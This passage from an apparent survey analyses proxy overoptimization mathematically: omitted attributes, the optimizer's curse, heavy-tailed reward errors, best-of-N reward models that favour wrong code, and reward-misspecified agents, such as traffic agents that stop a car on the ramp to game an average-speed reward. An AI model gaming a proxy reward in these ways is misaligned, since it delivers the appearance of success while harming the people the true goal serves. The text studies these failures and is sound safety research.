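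They also say the recommender meets the theorem's conditions, which isn't quite right. Squares also grow as numbers fall further below zero, so pushing well-being below zero would use up attention instead of freeing it. The optimizer therefore stops at zero, and true utility ends at 14.1 no matter how low well-being could go.

### Neth's example

Neth objects that the compactness theorem doesn't say that proxy optimization will do harm. It says only that it would if some lower bound were low enough. Neth's example has two attributes, x and y, which could be happiness and beauty. Both must be at least 0, and

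2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

V = x + y

U = x

True utility is highest when x = y. The limit then gives 2ˣ = 10, so each attribute is about 3.32 and true utility is about 6.64. An optimizer that maximizes only x reduces y to 0, which leaves 2ˣ = 19, so x and true utility are both about 4.25.

Whether this counts as harm depends on the starting point. The middle column of the next table assumes that the optimizer does not change y while there are spare resources.

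| Starting state | V at the start | V when resources run out | V at the proxy's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 6.58 | 4.25 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 6 | 4.25 |

The optimizer lowers true utility overall when it starts from (3, 3). If it starts from (2, 2) instead, it ends with a gain of 0.25, because y can't fall below 0. It still overoptimizes, since stopping earlier would have given a gain of 2.

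The example satisfies the compactness condition, so a lower bound far enough below zero would make the outcome as bad as anyone cares to specify:

| Lowest possible y | x at the proxy's maximum | True utility, V |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

The optimizer gives up 90 units of y between the last two rows to gain about 0.00007 units of x, and the proxy doesn't penalize this trade. A designer who wants to know how much harm an omission could do therefore needs to know how far the omitted quantity could fall, which can't be derived from the theorem.

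Neth's other objection is that compactness rules out any true utility with a floor. Suppose V can never be lower than 0. Then every state has a true utility of at least 0, including states where some attribute is minus a billion, so the set in the condition stretches to infinity. Yet proxies can obviously fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth replaces x + y with

V = 1/(1 + e^−(x + y))

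This formula always lies between 0 and 1 and ranks every state exactly as x + y does. The optimizer behaves as before, and true utility still falls from 0.998 at (3, 3) to 0.986, but the compactness condition no longer holds. The objection seems right, though it doesn't refute the theorem. "Arbitrarily low" only makes sense when utility has no lower bound, so a theorem with that conclusion could hardly apply to a utility that has one. But the objection means that compactness is the wrong test for ordinary harm, where the designer wants to know whether the result will be worse than today.

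### Two conditions about balance

Neth proposes two conditions to use in place of compactness, and both work with bounded utilities.

**Minimal Balance** holds if every feasible state that maximizes true utility has at least one omitted attribute above its lower bound. By the first theorem, the optimizer ends with every omitted attribute at its lower bound, so under this condition it never ends in a state that maximizes true utility.

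**Actual Balance** holds if some omitted attribute is now above its lower bound, and every feasible state in which that attribute is at its lower bound is worse than the present one. When this condition holds, the first theorem implies that the optimizer eventually leaves things worse than they were at the start.

Neth's example satisfies Minimal Balance from both starting points, (3, 3) and (2, 2), because the best state has y = 3.32. No state with y = 0 has true utility above 4.25, so Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), where true utility is 6, but fails at (2, 2), where it is 4.

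Neth also measures the two losses. The loss compared with the best state is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4, so finding and maximizing true utility would be worthwhile if doing so reduced utility by less than that. Compared with the present, the loss is about 1.75 if the starting state is (3, 3), while starting from (2, 2) gives a gain of about 0.25.

Actual Balance assumes much of what it is meant to show. It stipulates that the world would be worse with a certain attribute at its minimum, and the theorem adds only that the optimizer will take the world there. But it replaces a vague worry with a question that a designer can often answer without a formula: if this attribute fell as low as it can go, could any amount of what the proxy rewards make up for it? Neth's example is a university department that maximizes its number of publications. If the significance of each paper fell to nothing, no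 number of papers would make the department's research better than it is now. Answering the question requires only a ranking of outcomes, whereas compactness depends on a numerical scale for utility.

All of these results describe where the optimizer ends up in the long run, but not how fast it gets there, because the model allows any route. True utility might rise throughout a system's working life or fall from the first step. An optimizer with limited control over the world might never bring the omitted attributes near their lower bounds. Neth acknowledges that predictions about the short run would need assumptions about the optimization process. Proposals to stop early or change the proxy try to use the period before true utility declines.

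### Why omission should cause harm at all

Maximizing an incomplete proxy could simply produce less of what people want. It is less obvious why doing so should leave them worse off than before. Armstrong separates these two ideas in *The reverse Goodhart problem*. Maximizing the proxy U can't, by definition, raise true utility V more than maximizing V would. The claim that V will eventually fall is not true by definition, and it is false for some pairs of U and V.

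To construct such a pair, take any V that suffers when an optimizer maximizes U, and define

V′ = 2U − V

Under ordinary conditions U is close to V, so it is also close to V′ and looks like an equally good proxy for both. But whenever V falls as U rises, V′ rises more than twice as fast as U. If V = U − H, then V′ = U + H, so the omitted harm becomes an omitted benefit of the same size. In the airport drive, V′ would be the utility of a passenger who enjoys danger exactly as much as the designer dislikes it, and who would therefore value the drive at 144 km/h very highly.

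In *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong describes a nail factory where the true utility, V, is the number of real nails and the proxy is the number of straight pieces of metal. As the optimizer gains control of more of the world's metal, the number of straight pieces rises sharply and the number of nails falls sharply. An alternative utility, V′, is twice the number of straight pieces minus the number of nails. It also rises sharply, but nobody has ever wanted what it measures. Armstrong asks what we know about human values that makes V so much more plausible than V′.

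Armstrong suggests that an AI could make use of this knowledge. Let W = V − U be the proxy's unknown error, and suppose that every possible error is exactly as likely as its mirror image, −W. The errors then average out to zero, and an AI trying to maximize V can do no better than maximize U. Now suppose that the AI also knows that maximizing U would be worse for V than some default behaviour. It can discard every W that doesn't satisfy

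W(default) − W(maximizing U) > U(maximizing U) − U(default)

The right-hand side can't be negative, so an error and its mirror image never both satisfy this condition. The remaining errors therefore no longer average out to zero, which gives the AI a reason not to maximize U blindly. One reader objected that the AI could switch to a different policy that scores almost as well on U and is just as harmful. This seems hard to prevent without more information about W.

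Several readers proposed answers to the question itself. One was that V and V′ relate to U in different ways. If U is GDP and V is human flourishing, then V′ is twice GDP minus flourishing. That formula contains GDP, so there is an obvious reason for it to keep rising with GDP, while flourishing and GDP may have moved together only because of past circumstances. In reply to a similar point, Armstrong had said that V′ is no harder to define than V once U is known. This is true, but it doesn't explain why anyone's values would contain the proxy.

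The same reader argued that a correlation with no deeper cause should disappear once the optimizer moves far from familiar conditions, and that V should then drift back towards its average. This leads to a loss only if V is above average now. A reply to *All I know is Goodhart* argues that it is, because human values are already satisfied unusually well compared with what one would expect from the universe at large. Most ways of rearranging the atoms in a city would leave it with no running water. An optimizer that rearranges things for some unrelated purpose can therefore do much more accidental harm than good.

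The reply also illustrates a mechanism with a numerical example. Suppose V = x + 2y, and y has always been 10, so nobody has noticed that it matters. The current value of x is 2, and the designer chooses the proxy U = x. The two attributes draw on a shared pool, with x + y ≤ 20.

| Stage | x | y | Proxy, U | True utility, V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 10 | 2 | 22 |
| Pool fully used | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
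| Proxy at its maximum | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The loss would have begun immediately if the pool had been full at the start, and there would have been no loss if the pool had been unlimited. So someone who knew the form of both formulas but not the size of the pool couldn't tell when to stop.

Another reader thought the starting level mattered much less than this. Even if the world contained very little of what people value, a powerful optimizer with the wrong goal would still take resources that people could have used to improve it. The reply's author accepted the point. Competition for resources therefore explains the loss of future possibilities as well as present value, and only the loss of present value requires a good starting position.

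### When an omission is harmless

Competition for resources isn't enough to make optimizing a proxy harmful. Neth gives an example with the same true utility, V = x + 2y, and a similar limit, x + y ≤ 5, but with y as the proxy. The optimizer drives x to its lower bound, as the theorem predicts, but this maximizes V because each unit of resource adds 2 when spent on y and only 1 when spent on x. Whether optimization does harm therefore depends on whether the designer omitted the more valuable or the less valuable use of the resources.

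Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a more general version. Suppose the proxy includes the attributes with the highest sensitivities and scores them exactly as true utility would if the others stayed fixed. Suppose also that the optimizer wastes nothing, so that it reduces omitted attributes only to raise included ones. Then, close enough to the starting state, any increase in the proxy also increases true utility. The assumption about waste is essential because an optimizer free to destroy a large amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain elsewhere could do harm immediately, and the only safe response would be to switch it off at once.

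The recommender example shows why this guarantee is only local. An attribute at level s has sensitivity 1/(2s). At the start, revenue and quality have sensitivities of 1/4, while diversity and well-being have sensitivities of 1/12, so the designer was right to put the first two in the proxy. As the optimizer shifts resources toward revenue and quality, the sensitivities converge until all four attributes are at 5, where true utility peaks. Beyond that point, resources add more utility when they go to the omitted attributes, so every further shift away from them lowers true utility.

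Diminishing returns therefore explain most of the asymmetry in Armstrong's puzzle. A reader's example of the reverse problem has increasing returns, with true utility V = x² + y and proxy U = x. If x + y ≤ 20, moving from (2, 10) to the proxy's maximum at (20, 0) raises true utility from 14 to its maximum of 400. Some skills may work like this, when a beginner does better by mastering one strategy than by dabbling in two. But most of what people want from a city, a diet or a news feed has diminishing returns, and optimizing an objective that omits one of these things will eventually reduce it too far.

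### Proxies that pass a strict test

Designers usually check a proxy before relying on it. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) asked how strict a check must be to exclude the worst proxies. They define an optimizer as any procedure that concentrates probability on the states with the highest proxy scores as its power grows. They call a proxy catastrophic if every such optimizer brings average true utility to its minimum as power grows without limit. They call it η-catastrophic if every optimizer brings average true utility to η or below in the same limit, which allows for less extreme outcomes.

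In their simplest setting, the world has finitely many states, both measures run from 0 to 1, and the check ensures that U and V differ on at most a share β of the states. If no state has a true utility of 1, a catastrophic proxy can pass the check whenever β allows at least one error. The proxy only has to give the worst state a score of 1 and score every other state correctly. Cross and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that controls two railway switches.

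| What the trains do | True utility, V | A proxy that can pass, U |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and collide | 0.0 | 1.0 |

With 20 switches there would be about a million settings, and the check would have to confirm that the proxy was correct for every one.

The result is milder if some states are perfect. As long as V takes at least three different values, a catastrophic proxy must then be wrong about every perfect state as well as the worst one. If both trains going straight were worth 1, the proxy would need two errors, partly because the definition of catastrophic is so strong. A proxy that was wrong only about the collision would give the collision and the perfect outcome the same top score. It wouldn't count as catastrophic, because some optimizers would choose the perfect outcome,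 but others would still crash the trains.

Cross and colleagues' result for continuous worlds is starker. A state is now a point described by n numbers between 0 and 1, and U and V are continuous functions that each reach both 0 and 1 somewhere. The check draws states at random and ensures that the chance of U and V differing by more than α is below β. Whatever the true utility, and however small α and β are, some catastrophic proxy passes. To construct one:

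1. Start with a copy of V and trim its highest and lowest values slightly, by less than α.
2. At the worst state, add a narrow spike that reaches 1. This is now the only state with the top score.
3. At some other state, add a narrow spike down to 0, so that the proxy covers the full range.
4. Make both spikes so thin that a random draw lands in one with a probability below β.

The proof requires that no single state have a positive probability of being randomly drawn. If the check always included the worst state, no proxy that passed could be fully catastrophic, though near-catastrophic ones would remain.

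These theorems show only that such proxies exist, not that training would produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their own construction as not particularly natural. There is no evident reason for a learning method that favours simple functions to produce a thin spike at the single worst state. Estimating how likely such a proxy is would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training might produce. Cross and colleagues considered a distribution that favours simple functions, but the estimate then depends on the language used to measure simplicity. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) takes another approach, based on how much information the proxy carries about true utility.

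The results therefore show that agreement on nearly all sampled states can't prove that a proxy is safe under unlimited optimization. The 2ε argument showed that a limit on the error at every state is enough for such a proof. In *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, an informal account of the same work, Cross agrees that such a limit would exclude the worst proxies, but doubts that anyone could enforce it, since a change in one tiny region is enough to violate it.

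Cross and colleagues also studied proxies that depend on every attribute people care about and increase with each one, but may trade one against another at the wrong rate. If the set of possible states is bounded, an optimizer ends on its frontier, where no attribute can rise unless another falls. An η-catastrophic proxy of this type exists exactly when some point on the frontier has a true utility of η or less. They give the example of a restaurant AI whose objective includes both the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction. With the wrong trade-off, it serves as many meals as its budget allows and sacrifices satisfaction completely.

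Neth's example shows that including a term in the proxy may not help if its weight is too small. When the proxy omits y, the optimizer ends up with a true utility of 4.25, the lowest on the frontier. If the proxy is instead U = x + wy, any weight w below 1/19 gives the same result, because the optimizer still drives y to 0. With a weight of 0.25, a quarter of the right value, it stops at (4, 2), where true utility is 6, recovering nearly three quarters of the utility lost by omitting y. A designer who suspects that something is missing can therefore gain a lot from a rough guess at its weight, as long as the guess isn't close to zero.

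## How picking the highest score picks out errors

A proxy can include every necessary term with the right weight and still overstate the value of the option the optimizer chooses, because measurements contain errors. Suppose the errors are random and average zero, so each option's score is an unbiased estimate of its true utility. The highest score will still tend to be too high, because an option is more likely to score highest when it has a large error in its favour.

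Write the proxy as

U = V + X

where X is the error. This is the gap U − V again, but for now it is random noise and independent of V, so an option's true utility reveals nothing about its error. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law.

### The best of a thousand

Let V and X be independent, each following a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their variances add, so the score U has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24, so the highest of 1,000 scores averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6.

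For normal distributions centred on zero, the expected true utility of an option with score t is

E[V | U = t] = t × Cov(U, V)/Var(U)

Because X is unrelated to V, the covariance of U and V is the variance of V, which is 1, so the fraction is 1/2. The winner has an expected true utility of about 2.3, and the other 2.3 points of its score are error.

| Candidates | Score of the winner | True utility of the winner | Highest true utility available |
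|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

Selecting the highest score works in this case. The winner's true utility rises with the number of candidates and is always about 71% of what a perfect measure would have found. Arbital likewise notes that choosing the highest score is still the best strategy for normal distributions. The designer would be wrong to believe the score itself, which overstates the winner's true utility by 1.1 points with 10 candidates and by 3.4 with a million.

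### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this overstatement in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several projects and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen project will on average turn out worse than estimated. Smith and Winkler suggest that repeated disappointment may be one reason decision makers distrust such analyses.

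With three equally good options and errors with a standard deviation of 1, the expected disappointment is 0.85. It shrinks as the options move apart, because errors then have less influence on which one wins. According to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, the disappointment is 0.54 if neighbouring options differ by 1, and 0.07 if they differ by 3. The best option wins 73% and 98% of the time respectively. (A simulation error in the original paper had put the first of these disappointments at only 0.22.)

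The winner's curse occurs even with a single candidate if that candidate must pass a test. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers systems that propose changes to themselves and keep those that score better. Suppose that a change makes the system worse by an amount e, and that the measurement error has a standard deviation of e. The change will look like an improvement about 16% of the time. In those cases, the error averages 1.53e, so the change appears to improve the system by about half of e on average.

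Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, in which the analyst starts with a prior, a view of how good options usually are, and moves each estimate towards it. When V and X are both standard normal, this halves every score, which removes the expected disappointment but leaves the ranking and the choice unchanged.

The correction changes the choice only when some estimates are noisier than others. In Arbital's example, five actions are worth $10 each, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. Another five are worth −$20 each, and their errors have a standard deviation of $100. One of the bad actions has the highest estimate about 90% of the time, so choosing the highest estimate loses about $17 on average, compared with $5 for choosing at random.

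Suppose now that the analyst knows how large each estimate's error tends to be, and that true values average −$5 with a standard deviation of $15. The analyst can then adjust each estimate toward −$5, with larger adjustments for less reliable estimates. A bad action estimated at $96, which is typical for the highest of the five, drops to about −$3. A good action estimated at $12 barely changes, so it ranks first. According to Arbital, this works only if the prior and the assumed error sizes are right. A wide enough search will also find the options for which they are wrong.

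### What subtraction does to the error

Objectives of the form B − λC have an extra problem, because subtraction can cancel most of the signal while the errors add up. In an invented example, true benefit B∗ and true cost C∗ each have a standard deviation of 10 across the available options. Their correlation is 0.95, which is possible when larger projects bring more of both. The designer measures each with an independent error with a standard deviation of 2, and the weight λ is 1.

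1. Each measure has a variance of 100 + 4 = 104. Its correlation with the true quantity is 10/√104, or about 0.98.
2. True net value is B∗ − C∗. Its variance is 100 + 100 − 2 × 0.95 × 10 × 10 = 10, so its standard deviation is only about 3.2.
3. The two errors are independent, so subtracting one from the other gives a variance of 4 + 4 = 8.
4. Measured net value has a variance of 10 + 8 = 18. Its correlation with true net value is √(10/18), or about 0.75.
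5. The share of error in the measured variance is 8/18, or about 44%. If all the distributions are normal, this is also the expected share of error in any option's apparent advantage over the average.

A designer who tested the two measures separately would find a correlation of 0.98 for each and might reasonably expect the difference to be just as accurate. With 1,000 options, the winner would appear to be 13.8 points better than average but would really be about 7.6 points better. On average, half of the 6.1-point gap comes from overstating the winner's benefit and half from understating its cost, about 3.1 points each.

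The result depends heavily on how closely benefit and cost move together.

| Correlation of true benefit and true cost | Correlation of measured and true net value | Share of error in an apparent advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 7% |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 29% |
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 44% |
| 0.99 | 0.45 | 80% |

The share of error also depends on the weight. At a correlation of 0.95, a weight of 0.5 or 2 would reduce the share to 14%, because less of the benefit and cost would cancel. This doesn't justify choosing a wrong weight, because the optimizer would then maximize the wrong quantity, though more accurately.

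Correlation between the errors in measured benefits and costs can reduce or increase the error in net value. If both measures overestimate the size of the same projects, the errors partly cancel, and a correlation of 0.5 lowers the share of error from 44% to 29%. An optimistic forecaster who overstates benefits and understates costs makes the errors add together, and a correlation of −0.5 raises the share to 55%. A designer can check for these effects by comparing measured and true net value on a sample of options.

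Even at 44%, though, more selection still raises true utility. In this model, noise makes the optimizer less efficient but never makes it harmful.

### Light and heavy tails

That reassuring result depends on the normal distribution, whose extreme values are very rare. Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart Catastrophic?*, still assumed that V and X are independent but allowed other distributions. They studied how the average true utility of options scoring above a threshold t behaves as t rises without limit.

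- **Light-tailed error.** If large errors become rare faster than under an exponential distribution, as normal errors do, average true utility keeps growing. It has no limit unless V itself has one.
- **Heavy-tailed error.** Suppose that the error has a heavy tail, and that large errors are more common than equally large values of V by a factor that grows faster than t. Average true utility then returns to what it would be with no selection at all.
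- **Heavier-tailed utility.** If V has the heavier tail by the same margin, very high scores come almost entirely from high true utility.

A high score can come from V, from X or from a mixture, and the tails of their distributions determine which is most likely. Under a normal distribution, each further standard deviation above average reduces the probability by a larger factor than the last. Of the values at least 4 standard deviations above average, less than 1% are also at least 5 above. A mixture is therefore the most likely way to reach a high total. If V and X are both standard normal, a total of 8 is about nine million times as likely to come from 4 + 4 as from 8 + 0.

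With heavy tails, each further step outward reduces the probability density by a smaller factor than the last. Thomas and Kwa use a distribution whose density is proportional to e^(−√|x|). For a total of 100, the combination 100 + 0 is about 60 times as likely as 50 + 50, so either true utility or error usually supplies nearly all of the total. If the error has the heavier tail, the error is almost always the one that does. A little selection still raises average true utility, but that average falls back as the threshold rises further.

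"Catastrophic" in their title means only this return to the average. One reader objected that ending up where you started isn't very bad. Thomas and Kwa answered that they had borrowed the word from "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses a skill completely, and that nothing worse can happen while the error is independent. For any fixed error x, an option passes the threshold t if V is above t − x, and discarding options with low V can't reduce the average V, whatever x is. Thomas and Kwa also questioned whether the starting point is harmless, because a random plan by a very capable system might put the world into a random state.

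### When true utility has a maximum

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the same model in different notation. Their measure M is the goal G plus a discrepancy ξ, which is again independent of G in most of their results. They examine how well M and G still correlate among the options with the top fraction α of scores.

When the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the errors are exponential, the average goal of the selected options levels off as the score threshold rises. Once the threshold is above 1, every option needs a positive error to pass. Exponential errors are memoryless, meaning that however large an error already is, the expected excess beyond that is the same. Raising the threshold further therefore removes good and bad options in equal proportion. If the average error is 0.1, the average goal stays at about 0.9, and more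 selection neither raises nor lowers it.

When errors follow a power law, extreme errors are much more common. As the score threshold rises, the average goal value of the options that pass it first rises, then falls back to the average for all options. The larger a power-law error already is, the further past that size it is expected to go. Options with a low goal value need larger errors to pass the threshold, so they also tend to overshoot it by more. Among the options that pass, the highest scores therefore tend to belong to worse options, and the correlation between score and goal value becomes negative.

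El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rough rule from this. If ρ is the ordinary correlation between measure and goal, it can be counterproductive to select a smaller fraction than

α = √(1/ρ² − 1)

For ρ = 0.9 the rule gives nearly the top half of all options, and for ρ = 0.99 it gives the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. For the benefit measure in the subtraction example, the rule gives the top 20%. But if the goal and the errors are both normal, as they could be with the same correlation, the measure and the goal still correlate at about 0.7 among the top four options in a million, so the rule is far too strict for light tails. It can be too strict for heavy tails as well. In one of the paper's examples, where goal and error both follow power laws, the rule gives the top one in 256 options, but the harm begins only at about the top one in four million.

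They also tried log-normal errors, which are heavy-tailed but less so than a power law. In their numerical calculations, the goal seemed to rise, fall and then rise again to a new high, though they caution that these calculations may be unreliable. Any second rise couldn't last, because Thomas and Kwa's theorem covers log-normal errors and implies that the goal must eventually return to its average.

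A small test can also miss the rare cases that matter, just as checking 100 car trips would probably miss the rare dangerous ones. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a general version of this for best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest reward score. A defect in the top fraction δ of scores has little effect until N approaches 1/δ. In one of their simulations, the error distribution was so close to normal that true reward was still rising at 512 candidates, although in theory it must eventually fall.

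Evidence is mixed on whether real proxies have light or heavy tails. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports that widely used open reward models often look roughly light-tailed on familiar kinds of prompts. According to the paper, rare, very high rewards are plausible when prompts change or the model mis-scores an unusual answer. Training that searches for high rewards may also produce such answers. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that a KL penalty doesn't solve the problem if the tail is heavy.

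### How realistic is independence?

Thomas and Kwa call the independence of V and X a very strong assumption and say that real life violates it. More complicated plans probably have larger effects, good or bad, and are harder to evaluate, so both V and X would vary more among such plans. A review of their post called independence implausible because proxies usually fail by behaving differently in different domains. For example, smiles ordinarily indicate happy people, but not in a world with far more artificial smiling faces than humans.

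The airport drive fits the reviewer's description. Its error is the omitted crash risk, which depends entirely on speed, so an optimizer that selects higher speeds will get a larger error every time.

Dependence between the error and true utility isn't always a problem. When the proxy's only flaw is an omitted cost, true utility is V = U − H, where U is the proxy score and H is the omitted harm. The error H then depends on V by definition, because more harm means lower utility. But if H is unrelated to U, the highest-scoring option has average omitted harm, so its whole advantage in score is real and there is no optimizer's curse. The curse arises when harm rises with the score.

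If V and X are jointly normal, a designer can detect harmful dependence from an ordinary sample, because an option's expected true utility is a linear function of its score. As long as score and true utility are positively correlated, options with higher scores have higher expected true utility, however strong the selection. Under other kinds of dependence, the correlation can be high in ordinary data even though the top-scoring options have low true utility.

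The most surprising of these makes the measure more accurate. In an example from a comment under Thomas and Kwa's post, true utility V is standard normal, and the error is normal with a variance of 4 when V is between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. If the error had a variance of 4 everywhere, stricter selection would raise average true utility without limit. Removing the error from the best options stops this, because a score of 8 must then come either from a true utility of 8, which almost never occurs, or from a mediocre option with a large error. The comment gives the limit of average true utility as 0, but it is 1, the top of the noisy range, because mediocre options with higher V need slightly smaller errors to reach the same score.

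Gui and colleagues prove a related result for normal errors whose size depends on true reward. As the number of candidates grows, the true reward of the highest-scoring candidate approaches the level at which the errors are largest. If the worst options have the noisiest scores, as in Arbital's ten actions, picking the highest score eventually does worse than picking at random. In one simulation where true reward fell with more candidates, the score still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

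For questions with right and wrong answers, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe selection as a contest between the best-scoring right answer and the best-scoring wrong one. Suppose that scores are normal, with average μ and standard deviation σ, and that the subscripts c and w stand for correct and wrong. Among n answers, each group's highest score is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n). If correct answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, the wrong ones catch up at about

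n∗ = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

Suppose the scores of correct answers have a standard deviation of 1 and average one point higher than those of wrong answers. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25, n∗ is about 3,000, but if it is 1.5, n∗ is only about 7. The formula gives only a rough scale for the number of samples at which accuracy peaks, but it shows how much a small difference in spread can matter. If the scores of correct answers vary more than those of wrong answers, accuracy instead approaches 100% as the number of samples grows.

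The comment's example also shows that scoring good options precisely isn't enough, because bad options can still get high scores. This qualifies Thomas and Kwa's hopeful suggestion that really good plans might be easier to evaluate. Their example is a formal proof, which a computer can check. Proof checking is safe because wrong proofs almost never pass.

### How bad dependence can make it

If the error is independent of the goal, selecting the highest score does no worse than average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that it can do worse when the error depends on the goal. In their construction, the error has the same variance and a mean of zero for every value of the goal, so checking those two statistics would not reveal the problem. Only the shape of the error's tail differs, and the tail is thickest for the worst outcomes. As selection becomes stricter, the average value of the goal among the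 selected options falls without limit.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a simple recommendation system. A user asks for a little more or less of something, and the system adjusts what it shows. The user's requests drift towards what the system has already shown, which represents addiction. The measure is accurate except that it underestimates the strength of this drift. Across 100,000 randomly drawn versions of the system, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest measure scored 986 on the goal, while the version that did best on the goal scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard this as strong evidence about real systems, but it shows how feedback between a system and its users can create large errors.

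Good data doesn't necessarily prevent such failures. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model of how an outcome depends on the size of a treatment. The model is accurate and calibrated on historical data in which treatments were assigned at random. Yet it recommends the most extreme treatment, for which the actual outcome is zero, so none of the predicted benefit is real. The model is still accurate on average because few treatments in the historical data were like the one it recommends.

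Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the independence assumption and classify proxies by what happens to the goal as the threshold on the measure rises. In the best case, the measure stays correlated with the goal among top scorers and the goal approaches its maximum. They distinguish three other outcomes:

- **Benign.** The correlation among top scorers disappears, but the goal still approaches its maximum. Independent normal errors behave this way.
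- **Weak.** The goal stays below some level short of its maximum. This covers both the plateau under exponential errors and the return to the average under power-law errors.
- **Strong.** The goal approaches its minimum.

If the errors are independent, the strong outcome is impossible because the average goal value can't fall below its starting point. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had used "strong" for a milder outcome, a negative correlation among the top scorers. A falling correlation is a poor warning sign by itself because it also occurs in the benign case, where more selection still helps.

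Gui and colleagues looked for harmful dependence in 13 real reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers per question. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top eighth of answers by score were correct less often than average. All six involved writing code. In three of them, choosing the highest-scoring answer was worse than choosing at random even with two candidates, and with 32 it lowered accuracy by 8 to 17 percentage points. The other 59 combinations showed no such problem, but tests with 32 answers can't show what would happen in a search through thousands.

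## What experiments show as optimization increases

To observe overoptimization, an experimenter has to score the same behaviour with both the proxy and a stand-in for true utility. Nobody can compute true utility, so each result depends partly on the choice of stand-in.

### Nine flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote the true rewards themselves. They used four simulated environments: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane flies over a river and shoots enemies. In each one they chose a true reward, made flawed versions of it, trained agents on those versions and measured both scores. The nine flaws were of three kinds:

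- **Wrong weight.** The proxy counts the right things but gives one of them too little importance.
- **Wrong concept.** The proxy measures something else in place of the goal, such as average speed in place of commuting time. Pan and colleagues also put omitted costs in this group.
- **Wrong scope.** The proxy covers only part of the area that matters.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Kind | Did true reward fall? |
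|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too little weight on acceleration | Weight | No |
| Traffic | Too little weight on lane changes | Weight | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Concept | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes, suddenly |
| COVID | Too little weight on health | Weight | No |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Concept | Yes, suddenly |
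| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Weight | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | Concept | No |
| Glucose | Health risk instead of treatment cost | Concept | Yes, gradually |

True reward fell for five of the nine proxies, including one of the four with wrong weights and three of the four with wrong concepts. This fits the earlier result that a modest error in a weight often does little harm, but nine cases are too few to rank the kinds of flaw, especially as the researchers chose the size of each error.

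The last column describes what happened as the agents' neural networks grew. Pan and colleagues increased the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. They also tried three other ways of adding optimization pressure, each in a single environment. In traffic, they let the agent choose its acceleration more precisely, which lowered true reward and left the proxy about the same. In the COVID simulation, they gave the agent better information by testing more people at random, and true reward fell slightly. In Riverraid, they trained for longer on the proxy that underweights smooth movement, and true reward rose at first and then fell. The table lists that proxy as harmless because larger networks didn't lower true reward. Testing a proxy under one kind of optimization pressure therefore doesn't show that it is safe under others.

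### The car that never merges

In one traffic environment, cars from a ramp join a busy highway. The agent controls some cars, and simulated human drivers control the rest. The true reward depends on average commuting time, but the proxy uses average speed instead. Agents with small networks merged, slowing the highway traffic a little. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. The result resembles the blocked on-ramps that Laidlaw and colleagues later reported, but here the same proxy produced acceptable or terrible driving depending on network size.

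An example with invented numbers shows why the two measures disagree. Suppose 19 cars are on the highway, one is on the ramp, and each car has 3 km to go. The simulation ends after 10 minutes and records a time of 10 minutes for any car that hasn't arrived.

| Ramp car | Highway speed (km/h) | Ramp car's speed (km/h) | Average speed (km/h) | Average commute (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merges | 90 | 80 | 89.5 | 2.0 |
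| Stops | 100 | 0 | 95.0 | 2.2 |

Stopping one car can lower the average speed by only a limited amount, because a car's speed can't fall below zero, but there is no limit to how much it can raise the average commuting time. If the simulation ran for an hour, average speed would still be 95 km/h, but the average commute would be 4.7 minutes.

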